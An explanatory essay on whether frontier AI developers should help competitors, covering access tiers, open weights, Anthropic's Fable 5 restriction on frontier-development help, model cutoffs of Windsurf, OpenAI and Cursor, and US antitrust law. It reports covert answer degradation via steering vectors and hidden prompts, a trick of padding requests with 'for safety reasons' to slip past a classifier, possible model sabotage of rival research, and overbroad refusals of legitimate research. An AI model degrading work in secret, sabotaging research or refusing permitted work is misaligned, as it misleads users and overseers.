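# Should a leading AI developer help its rivals? Competitive lead, access to frontier models and open-weight development

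## What kinds of help can a leading AI developer give its rivals?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. These companies sell access to their models to other firms, some of which also build models. A leading developer therefore has to decide what to share with its competitors: access to its model, the model itself, the research behind it, or only what it has learned about making such models safe.

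A leading AI developer can sell a rival access to its best model, which the rival can then use to write training code for its own models. The leader earns a fee but speeds up a company that hopes to overtake it. Something close to this happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose engineers wrote code with Claude through a programming tool named Cursor until Claude stopped responding there in January 2026. According to a staff memo in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*, Cursor had told xAI that Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. xAI co-founder Tony Wu, who wrote the memo, expected productivity to suffer but thought the loss would force xAI to develop its own coding models, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude deepening rivalry in the AI race*. Wu had a workforce to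 encourage, and he gave no figure for the lost productivity. Still, he described both effects a refusal can have, which are to slow the rival and to give it a reason to stop depending on the leader.

### What goes into a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides AI model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they feed this data to a neural network, which is made up of simple, connected processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

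Later training, called post-training, prepares the base model for use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code. This stage takes less computing power than earlier training but much more human labour. The developer then adds filters, tools and an interface, and either releases the system or keeps it for internal deployment, which means the developer's own use of its models, released or not. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

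That figure excludes most of the cost of finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went to the training runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares spent on final runs were 22.6% and 12.3%. If most of the money goes into finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leader can avoid much of that spending. Followers should then spend a larger share on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is only slightly higher than OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence from three companies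 inconclusive.

A leading developer can sometimes give its rivals computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents chips to both Anthropic and Google. The leader can also supply data, since its model's answers can be used to train a rival's model, a practice called distillation. Rivals also learn from publications and rumours, and Denain and Wu add that merely knowing that something is possible helps a follower aim its efforts. Research staff are harder to share, although a model that writes training code already does part of their work. If AI research became automated, with AI systems designing, training and testing new ones, access to the leader's model would in effect give a rival additional research staff.

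### From revocable access to permanent copies

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. For a developer worried about rivals, the most important difference between points on this scale is how much access it can later withdraw.

**API access** is the easiest kind of help to end. An API lets customers' software send requests to a model it does not hold, and a closed model is one that outsiders can use only through an API or another service run by the developer or a partner. The rival can use the model for coding, analysis and debugging, collect its outputs, and study its behaviour. It may learn more than the developer intends. Solaiman notes that outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by querying them. The leader can log requests, limit their number, block some subjects and close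 the account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Shevlane with naming this arrangement "structured access". It works only if the developer knows who the customer is, and xAI's engineers reached Claude through another company's product. Closing the account also does not take back help already given, such as code the rival has written with the model.

**Access for selected partners** limits who can use a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic restored its Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Only rivals among the partners benefit directly, by getting a strong model before the general public does. The developer can still withdraw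 the service. Two weeks before restoring Mythos 5, Anthropic had taken it and its sister model Fable 5 offline, days after their launch, to comply with a government directive. But withdrawal does more harm when the partners are few and have begun to rely on the model to protect their systems. The developer may also have to share the choice of partners with a government, which OpenAI said it did not want as the long-term default.

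**Published research** lets the developer choose the timing and level of detail, but the developer has no control after publication. A paper on a training method, with the code and settings, lets a competitor reproduce the result without repeating the failed attempts. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, and every competitor could build on it. Google DeepMind has since become more cautious. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relays a Financial Times story in which researchers said the company now holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer work today.

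**Safety findings** include methods for testing a model, reports of incidents and descriptions of safeguards that failed. Developers publish some of them in system cards, the documents in which they report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests what would be worth sharing: ways to test before release whether someone could retrain a model for harm, ways to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable, and measures of how far developers have automated their own research. Sharing such findings lets a rival avoid mistakes the leader has already made. The leader cannot take a finding back after sharing it, and some findings are sensitive because an attack on one model may work on others until their developers fix them. The leader can still choose who receives a finding and how long to wait before publishing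 it more widely.

**Released weights** are the most extreme form of help. The rival receives the finished model and can run it, study it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Hardware still limits who can use a very large model, and a licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot shut off access. Hosting sites can delete their own copies but not those on private machines, and nobody can make users install a corrected version. A gradual release may also fail. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

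An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without its training data or full recipe. People often call these models open source, but open-source AI is a stricter standard that also requires code and enough information about the training data to rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition. A competitor can use and modify a model with the weights alone, but it would also learn how to make the next one if it had the data and code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the benefits and risks of a release depend on exactly which combination of parts the developer makes public.

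### Capability help and safety help

Capability help is anything that lets a rival build a stronger model sooner, and safety help is anything that lets it make its models safer. A leader might sensibly want to give safety help and refuse capability help. Some items are easy to classify. For example, an account of how an AI agent escaped its test environment is safety help, and a faster way to run pretraining is capability help.

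Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a network when it produces an answer, can help a rival with both safety and capabilities. Given a tool that picks out the internal activity behind a false statement, for example, a rival could catch a deceptive model before release, but it could also find out why its model fails at long calculations and fix that in the next training run. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, counts faster progress in capabilities among the possible harms of such research, and warns that techniques which strengthen a model against attack may also help people design stronger attacks. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a method for reading and steering a model's internal states, argues that the method does not broadly improve general ability, because the underlying model stays fixed and the method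 only nudges its behaviour. That is a fair answer for the method as described, but it leaves open what a competitor might learn from the method about building a different model.

The problem extends well beyond interpretability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) introduced the term "capabilities externalities" for the gains in general ability that safety work produces as a side effect. One of its examples is work on truthfulness. A model that gives more true answers is also more accurate, and every developer wants to sell accuracy, so the paper recommends narrower targets such as honesty and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). *Safetywashing* (2024) tested safety benchmarks and found that many largely track general capability, and that it is difficult to predict which ones do not. Some methods do make models more robust without making them more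 capable in general. But a leader who wants to share only safety help would have to measure how each method affects capability, rather than rely on whether the research is labelled as safety work.

### A lead in time and a gap in scores

How much this help matters depends on how far ahead the leader is. Here, a lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, and a gap in scores is the difference in points on a test on a given day. Mozilla reports both measures for closed and open-weight models. On 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model scored five points below the best closed one on an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from many benchmarks. The average gap on Epoch's index was eight points, or about four months.

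A leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Mozilla also used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, in human working time. On Mozilla's simplified calculation, open-weight models trail by 4.4 months and the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The closed leader can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed at 4.4, the ratio would rise to about 2.8. Tests with a maximum score understate the gap between models near full marks, because their scores look alike however many months separate them. A measured lag also shows only how long followers took to reach a level that the leader has since passed, while the lead a developer cares about depends on how long they will take to reach its current level.

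### Profit and safety

Developers who refuse to help rivals cite competition, safety or, often, both. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld many details of the model's design and training data for both reasons, as *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) records. Anthropic gave similar reasons in 2026 when it limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models. In the system card passage that Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic cites both the power of recent models to speed up their own development and its existing ban on using Claude to develop competitors. It has since revised the safeguard.

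The commercial and safety reasons for refusing to help rivals coincide because they apply to the same kinds of help. Sharing a method that lets a rival build a stronger model sooner loses the leader customers. It also looks dangerous if the leader thinks the rival is careless or the whole race is too fast. A leader concerned with either safety or market power would therefore refuse. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, an August 2026 opinion piece in The American Conservative, treats the company's safety case against permissive rules for open weights as cover for a wish to control the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that he wants to ban open weights, and asks for mandatory safety tests and action against large-scale distillation. Both measures would also suit Anthropic's business, which is a good reason to examine the safety argument closely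 but does not prove it false.

Safety and commercial motives sometimes favour different decisions. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back research in which Google's own models did poorly. Withholding such results does not keep a dangerous method from anyone. A developer can also profit from helping a rival. In May 2026, four months after xAI's engineers lost access to Claude, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the entire capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre, which Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) put at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

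## Why did Anthropic limit Claude Fable 5's help with building frontier models?

Anthropic said it limited Fable 5's help because the model might speed up other developers of powerful AI whose safeguards did not match Anthropic's. It released the model on 9 June 2026 with a restriction on requests about building frontier models, and did not tell users when the restriction had weakened an answer. After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it.

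Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a restricted model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model the company has trained. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had at first judged models of this class too dangerous to release, but now trusted the new safeguards to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

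### A safeguard that users could not see

The restriction on AI development applied to requests aimed at building frontier large language models, the kind of network behind Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic gave three examples: pretraining pipelines, the software that supplies the training data; distributed training infrastructure, which splits one training run across thousands of chips and keeps them synchronised; and the design of machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips themselves.

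When a user asked Fable 5 for forbidden help with cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answered and the user saw a notice. For requests about frontier development, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic lowered the quality of the answer and showed no notice. The original passage, which the blogger Simon Willison copied before Anthropic replaced it, lists three methods as examples.

Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. The developer's software can add an instruction that the user never sees, such as one to keep the answer general.

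Steering vectors change the numbers a model computes internally. While the model processes a request, each layer holds a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Researchers can record these numbers for examples that show some trait and for examples that lack it, then subtract the second average from the first to get a vector v associated with the trait. If the developer adds a multiple of v to a layer's numbers h, so that the next layer receives h + αv, the trait grows stronger, or weaker when α is negative. *Representation Engineering*, discussed above, describes such methods.

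Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples by adding a small set of new weights and training only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. In a common form, the developer pairs a large table of weights with two thin ones. For example, a 10,000 by 10,000 table has 100 million weights, and two 10,000 by 16 tables add 320,000, or about 0.3% as many. Because the addition is so small, the developer can easily switch it on for flagged requests and off for all others.

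Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This is a small share overall, but it could be a large share of those organisations' traffic. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount, Anthropic would have weakened 30% of the answers they received. If each sent ten times the average, it would have weakened 3%. In *AI inequality*, adlrocha suspects that these organisations are among the heaviest users.

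Anthropic disclosed the policy on the day of release, in a paragraph of a 319-page document, and hid only the individual interventions, though some coverage made the whole policy sound secret. Someone who had read the document knew that Anthropic had made Fable 5 answer certain requests badly, but could not tell whether a particular answer had been made worse. Fortune (2026) also described the hidden safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, which the original text expressly ruled out.

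### From hidden weakening to visible refusal

The protest began within hours of the release, and on 10 June Anthropic told journalists that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson said the company had made the wrong tradeoff. Anthropic then explained the original choice through its developer account on X (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, and it had wanted to release the model quickly with few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

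In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts the argument that users who see every refusal can reword a request until it passes. The developer then has to block a wider range of requests to stop determined users. He quotes a user who claimed to get help with interpretability research by writing "for safety reasons" every six words and never using "improve". Mowshowitz took this as mostly a joke, but someone with worse intentions could try the same thing.

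Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. Under the new text, a classifier, a program that sorts requests by topic, screens for frontier model development, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request goes to Anthropic's latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at release, and the user sees which model answered. In the API, the system blocks the request by default and returns a category label giving the reason. The customer's software can then send the request to another model, or the customer can ask Anthropic to do so automatically.

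A rival whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 still gets substantial help. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 made it about 70 times faster on average and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. Anthropic equates any speedup above four times with four to eight hours of human work. Part of the gap arose because Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further improvements. Its strongest attempts came close to those of the older Opus 4.7, which averaged about 51 times, so a rival might recover some of the lost performance by making Opus 4.8 keep working. Opus 4.8 also trailed on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark of real software projects, where it scored 13.4% and Fable 5 scored 29.3%.

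Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. In the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of the areas it restricts. It gave the same two examples in the Fable 5 summary, although it also restricted that model's help with AI development, so the new summary does not show whether that restriction has changed.

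### The fear of speeding up others

The revised Fable 5 card bases the restriction on section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February. Most of the report covers dangers from Anthropic's own models, and the company rated those dangers low or very low. Section 6.1 adds that even if Anthropic makes its own models safe, its work may help other developers build equally dangerous models sooner, and those developers may not have comparable safeguards.

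Anthropic described several ways this could happen. Competitors could distil its models, obtain leaked research, or study its models to work out how it had improved them. Its commercial success could also attract investment to the whole industry, and its demand for computing power could lead suppliers to produce more. Anthropic did not list the case of a rival asking Claude to write its training code. The Fable 5 restriction extends the argument to that case but does not address most of the routes Anthropic listed. For example, if Anthropic's success draws money into AI, selling Fable 5 does so too, regardless of which requests the classifier blocks.

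Anthropic was also openly unsure of the argument. It wrote in June that it did not know how severe the risks of acceleration were, and in February that acceleration might raise or lower risk overall. It said faster progress could raise risk by leaving less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, less time to refine safety practices, and less time for the world to adapt and regulate. But faster progress could also lower risk by preserving the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It could also mean that advanced AI arrives through today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, or before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress would be even faster.

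A company unsure whether faster AI progress is good can still have good reason to refuse a particular rival. If it matters that democracies stay ahead, for instance, helping a developer in an authoritarian state would be harmful even if faster progress among American companies were not. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic named foreign adversaries as the restriction's main target, because contract terms and account bans barely affect them. That would fit the card's remark about slowing the actors most willing to violate Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing models. But section 1.5 of the card, which sets out the restriction, does not mention foreign adversaries, and the classifier also applies to domestic developers.

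Mowshowitz also noticed a tension within the card. Anthropic restricted Fable 5 because it could speed up frontier development, yet judged that the underlying model, Mythos 5, fell short of its threshold for automated AI research. The two positions are compatible because that threshold is very high. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress and found none, nor did it think Mythos 5 was close to replacing its researchers. It did find that AI was speeding up its own work meaningfully, mostly in engineering rather than in research judgment. Pretraining pipelines and distributed training are engineering, so the classifier blocks the kind of help that Anthropic says it finds useful. A rival could gain months from such help even if research were far from fully automated.

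Section 2.4.3.1 of the card makes a different safety argument. If Claude had harmful goals of its own, it could sabotage a rival AI company's research, perhaps including its safety research. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, and its ban on such use further reduces the opportunity for sabotage. It adds that the new restriction gives frontier developers less incentive to use Fable 5 for important research. This argument would support refusing even a very careful rival, since the danger comes from the model. It applies just as much inside Anthropic, where staff use Mythos 5 extensively, but Anthropic can monitor that use far more closely.

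### The damage done by secrecy

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who quotes the original passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was among the angriest critics. He called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way. A researcher who gets poor training code from a model would normally conclude that the model is weak at the task or that the instructions were unclear, and had no good way to check whether the hidden safeguard was the cause instead. A researcher comparing Fable 5 with other models on such tasks could therefore have published misleading results.

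This objection stands even though only a small share of traffic was affected. Mowshowitz argues that the harm depends on how many people suspect interference, which could be far more than the number who experience it. He would prefer a visible safeguard even if it fired ten times as often. Anthropic also had little goodwill at the time. Goldman recalls that earlier in 2026, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse.

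The secrecy also weakened one of Anthropic's own protections against sabotage by Claude. Anthropic cannot watch Claude closely inside other companies, so it relies partly on those companies noticing clumsy or inexplicable actions if the model tries to sabotage their research. Anthropic already rates this protection as weak. If it secretly makes the model worse at the same research, the companies can attribute behaviour that should alarm them to Anthropic's limits.

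Trying to make a model worse at one subject can disrupt its reasoning in ways the developer did not intend. In section 7.6 of the card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of "apparent distress", which the company tracks in case its models have welfare that matters morally. By its own measures, the released version of the safeguard did not increase apparent distress. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 expressed a preference for the visible version, though it still raised some concerns.

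In Anthropic's defence, Mowshowitz points out that every AI company limits its models in ways users cannot see. For example, companies train models to avoid sexual or violent material without notifying users of the effects. But trained behaviour is present for every user, so outside testers can measure it. Anthropic's intervention applied only to requests that its software had flagged, and it gave users no sign that it had happened. Mowshowitz himself thought the secrecy was a bad mistake, and he praised Anthropic for reversing it within 48 hours.

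### More visible, less precise

Making the safeguard visible ended the secrecy but meant it would catch more harmless requests, as Anthropic warned when it apologised. Anthropic had estimated the affected traffic at 0.03% in the original card. It gave no new figure in the revised section, and said only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

The other safeguards suggest how imprecise a visible classifier can be. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 practical programming tasks, Opus 4.8 took over after a safety refusal in 20.9% of the trials. These refusals probably came from safeguards such as the one for cybersecurity, because the safeguard on AI development did not yet hand requests to another model when Anthropic first published the card. Mowshowitz put the combined rate for all the visible safeguards at about 5% in ordinary use.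 Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

It is hard to enforce limits on frontier development because other projects involve much of the same work. A university group training a modest open model also needs a pretraining pipeline, and its request for debugging help may look much like one from a large competitor. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the policy by imagining Claude becoming "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Most medical research should fall outside the categories Anthropic named, but a group training a large model on biological data might need the same infrastructure as a frontier developer. More broadly, Neyshabur feared that concentrating these abilities in a few companies would slow science. Willison would remove this category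 of refusals.

Mowshowitz replies that critics compare Fable 5 with an unrestricted model that Anthropic was never going to offer the public. They had Opus 4.8 before the release, and afterwards they had a better model for about 95% of their requests and Opus 4.8 for the rest. The reply is more convincing for cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic had serious evidence of danger, than for AI development, where the company admitted that it did not know how severe the risk was.

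### Whose interest does the restriction serve?

Even a visible and perfectly accurate classifier would leave Anthropic free to use its best model for AI research while denying competitors that use. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, called this "the opposite of the safe path", arguing that the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. In a post quoted by Fortune, he proposed that the company with the top model agree not to use it for frontier research and that everyone else have access to it. He claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, stand still.

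The claim is too strong. If the leader's model is at level 100 on some scale and a rival's is at 90, the rival might use the leader's model to help build one at level 105, which would advance the frontier. Under Howard's rule the new leader would then have to stop too, but others could overtake it in the same way. His proposal would share out power more evenly and might slow progress, since no company could use the best model to build its successor. It would also require the leader to help its rivals overtake it, and Howard does not explain why a company would agree to that.

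His criticism of Anthropic is stronger than his alternative. In the revised card, Anthropic gave two concerns: the overall pace of AI development and other developers' safeguards. Refusing to help rivals directly addresses the concern about safeguards, because it delays companies that might be careless. It does much less to slow the overall pace as long as Anthropic keeps using Mythos 5 to speed up its own work. It could still do so indirectly, if a leader with no close competitor felt able to take more time.

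In section 6.2 of its risk report, Anthropic argues for staying at the front. It says that building some of the world's best models allows it to develop safety methods practical enough for others to adopt, and to speak to governments with more authority. It also says that it would not preserve its position at all costs. On this view, whatever keeps Anthropic ahead also serves safety, which makes its motives hard to judge from outside. The release came just over a week after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

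Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the hidden safeguard had done lasting harm to the cause of AI safety. In a post that Goldman quotes, he called it "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. After the reversal, according to Mowshowitz, Ball thought that Anthropic should have known better but had quickly done the right thing, and that its remaining safeguards were crude but basically necessary.

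Mowshowitz thinks a company may refuse to let customers use its product to build a competing one, whether for commercial reasons, safety reasons or both, as long as it refuses openly. Anthropic could remove such customers from Fable 5, close their accounts or admit only approved customers. This is a good defence of Anthropic's right to refuse, but it does not establish the card's claim that refusing makes the world safer.

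SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared the policy to the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to adlrocha. That treaty also let a few powers keep a technology that the other members promised not to acquire. But those members agreed to it in exchange for promises of help with civilian nuclear power and negotiations towards disarmament. Anthropic set its terms alone and offered competitors nothing comparable.

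Anthropic could have tied access to safety instead. For biology, it planned a programme that would give vetted users the abilities that Fable 5 withholds. A similar programme for AI developers could require proof of strong safeguards, which would address the worry about careless rivals much more directly. This would be hard to run, because Anthropic would have to inspect its competitors or find an inspector those competitors trusted. The card's section on the new safeguards doesn't describe such a programme, so even rivals with excellent safeguards are refused.

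## When do developers cut off competitors, and does competition law allow it?

Developers have cut off competitors when a rival bought, or seemed about to buy, one of their customers, and when a rival used their model while building its own. Their contracts usually allow this. American and European competition law will usually allow it too, as long as the rival can buy a comparable model elsewhere.

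### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all forbid customers from using their models to compete with them, but some of the bans are much broader than others.

| Developer | What the customer may not use | What the customer may not build with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The service | "a competing product or service", including competing AI models |
| xAI | The service or its output | "models or services that compete with xAI" |
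| Google | The service | "models that compete with the Services" |
| OpenAI | The output | "artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services" |

Anthropic's wording comes from its *K12 Terms*, the company's contract for schools, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes the same clause from Anthropic's general commercial terms. OpenAI's wording comes from its *Business Terms*, which add some exceptions. xAI's comes from ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Competing AI Development*, a record of xAI's consumer terms as of May 2026. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, quotes Google's clause.

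OpenAI and Google forbid customers from using their models to build competing models, but not other competing products, so a start-up may use them to make a coding tool that competes with their own. Anthropic and xAI forbid such tools too. Brookings points out that Anthropic could use its clause against Cursor, which competes with Claude Code and has been one of Anthropic's best customers. Anthropic has kept selling to Cursor, so it has been choosing when to enforce the clause.

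OpenAI's ban depends on what the customer does with the model's output. A rival that trains on ChatGPT's answers clearly breaks it. A rival that has the model write its training code probably does too, because code is also output. It is less clear whether a company "develops" a model with OpenAI's output when it only compares that output with its own model's. Anthropic's clause also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competing product. This matters for a tool like Cursor, which xAI's engineers used to access Claude until January 2026.

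### Windsurf and OpenAI

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf made a coding tool that ran on several companies' models, and the press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for the full capacity. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers. Brookings suspects Anthropic had another motive, because it was trying to sell Claude Code to the same programmers.

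Anthropic cut off its customer Windsurf at a few days' notice because of OpenAI's planned purchase of the company, which was never completed. Another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Claude then returned to the product.

Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access to Claude about two months after it cut off Windsurf, and the press learned of it only after it had taken effect. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models in coding, writing and safety before launching GPT-5. Anthropic called this a breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and that it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. This offer only partly separates safety help from capability help, because OpenAI can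 use a test that shows where Claude writes better code than GPT-5 to decide what to improve.

### Cursor

OpenAI gave Cursor much more warning. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for. The contract also gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so it could not wait indefinitely to see how SpaceX behaved. Cursor would keep the existing models until the cutoff but receive no new ones.

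OpenAI said it acted because it did not trust the new owner. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI added that the capabilities of its upcoming model, Astra, gave it a greater duty to control how the model is used. These grounds were specific, but OpenAI had also spent much of the year fighting Musk in court.

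Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, answered that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Musk said he did not care.

Cursor's users would still have had some access to OpenAI's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained that they could pay OpenAI directly and connect their own accounts to Cursor, although this would not work for autocomplete or cloud agents. They could also install OpenAI's coding extension in the editor. These workarounds somewhat weaken the argument from distrust, since OpenAI's output would still have appeared inside software that SpaceX owned.

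On 12 November OpenAI extended the access instead of ending it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the tool now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra. SpaceX therefore got better models than the ones OpenAI had planned to withdraw.

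OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, but gave no details. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that neither company disclosed the financial terms. TechCrunch guessed at OpenAI's motives, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats the guesses as unconfirmed. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Outsiders who haven't seen the contract cannot tell whether the new protections resolved OpenAI's worry about misuse or whether the threatened cutoff was partly a way to get better terms.

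### The right to refuse in American law

A company that loses access to a model could sue under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American law against monopolisation. It would have to prove that the supplier has monopoly power in some market and gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals rather than by offering a better product.

American courts generally let a supplier choose its customers. The Supreme Court stated this principle in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), with an exception for a supplier that aims to create or maintain a monopoly. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) expect courts to apply the same principle to AI. They conclude that courts would probably view demanding a customer's data in exchange for access as part of a developer's right to choose its business partners. Refusing a customer access altogether is an even clearer use of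 that right.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement, and refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at full retail price to put together its own package. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company. The larger company had no convincing business reason for abandoning a long-standing and apparently profitable arrangement or for turning away sales at its normal price, which suggested that it was willing to lose money to weaken its rival.

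In *Trinko* (2004), the Court read this exception narrowly. A customer complained that Verizon, which controlled the local telephone network in New York, had given competing phone companies poor access to it. The Court rejected the claim and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had sold this access only because a telecommunications law required it to. The Court also warned that forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing, and leaves judges to set prices and terms.

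### Would Windsurf have had a case?

Windsurf resembled the smaller ski company in that it had been a paying customer, it wanted to keep paying, and Anthropic refused to sell it what others could buy. Unlike Verizon, Anthropic had chosen to enter this business.

But Anthropic had better reasons for refusing than the ski company did. It was short of computing power, so it could sell Windsurf's capacity to other customers and might have lost no money by refusing. It also had a plausible reason to avoid helping OpenAI. A court might still have found the dispute close, because Windsurf could have replied that OpenAI did not yet own it, and that Anthropic could have waited for the sale or limited what Windsurf was allowed to pass on.

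Windsurf would probably never have reached that dispute, because it would first have had to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power. At the end of 2025, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated Anthropic's share of the enterprise market for AI models at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, according to Brookings. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, a federal appeals court considered 90% enough for a monopoly, doubted that 60% or 64% would be, and said that 33% certainly was not. Anthropic's estimated share was well below the 60% that the court doubted was enough.

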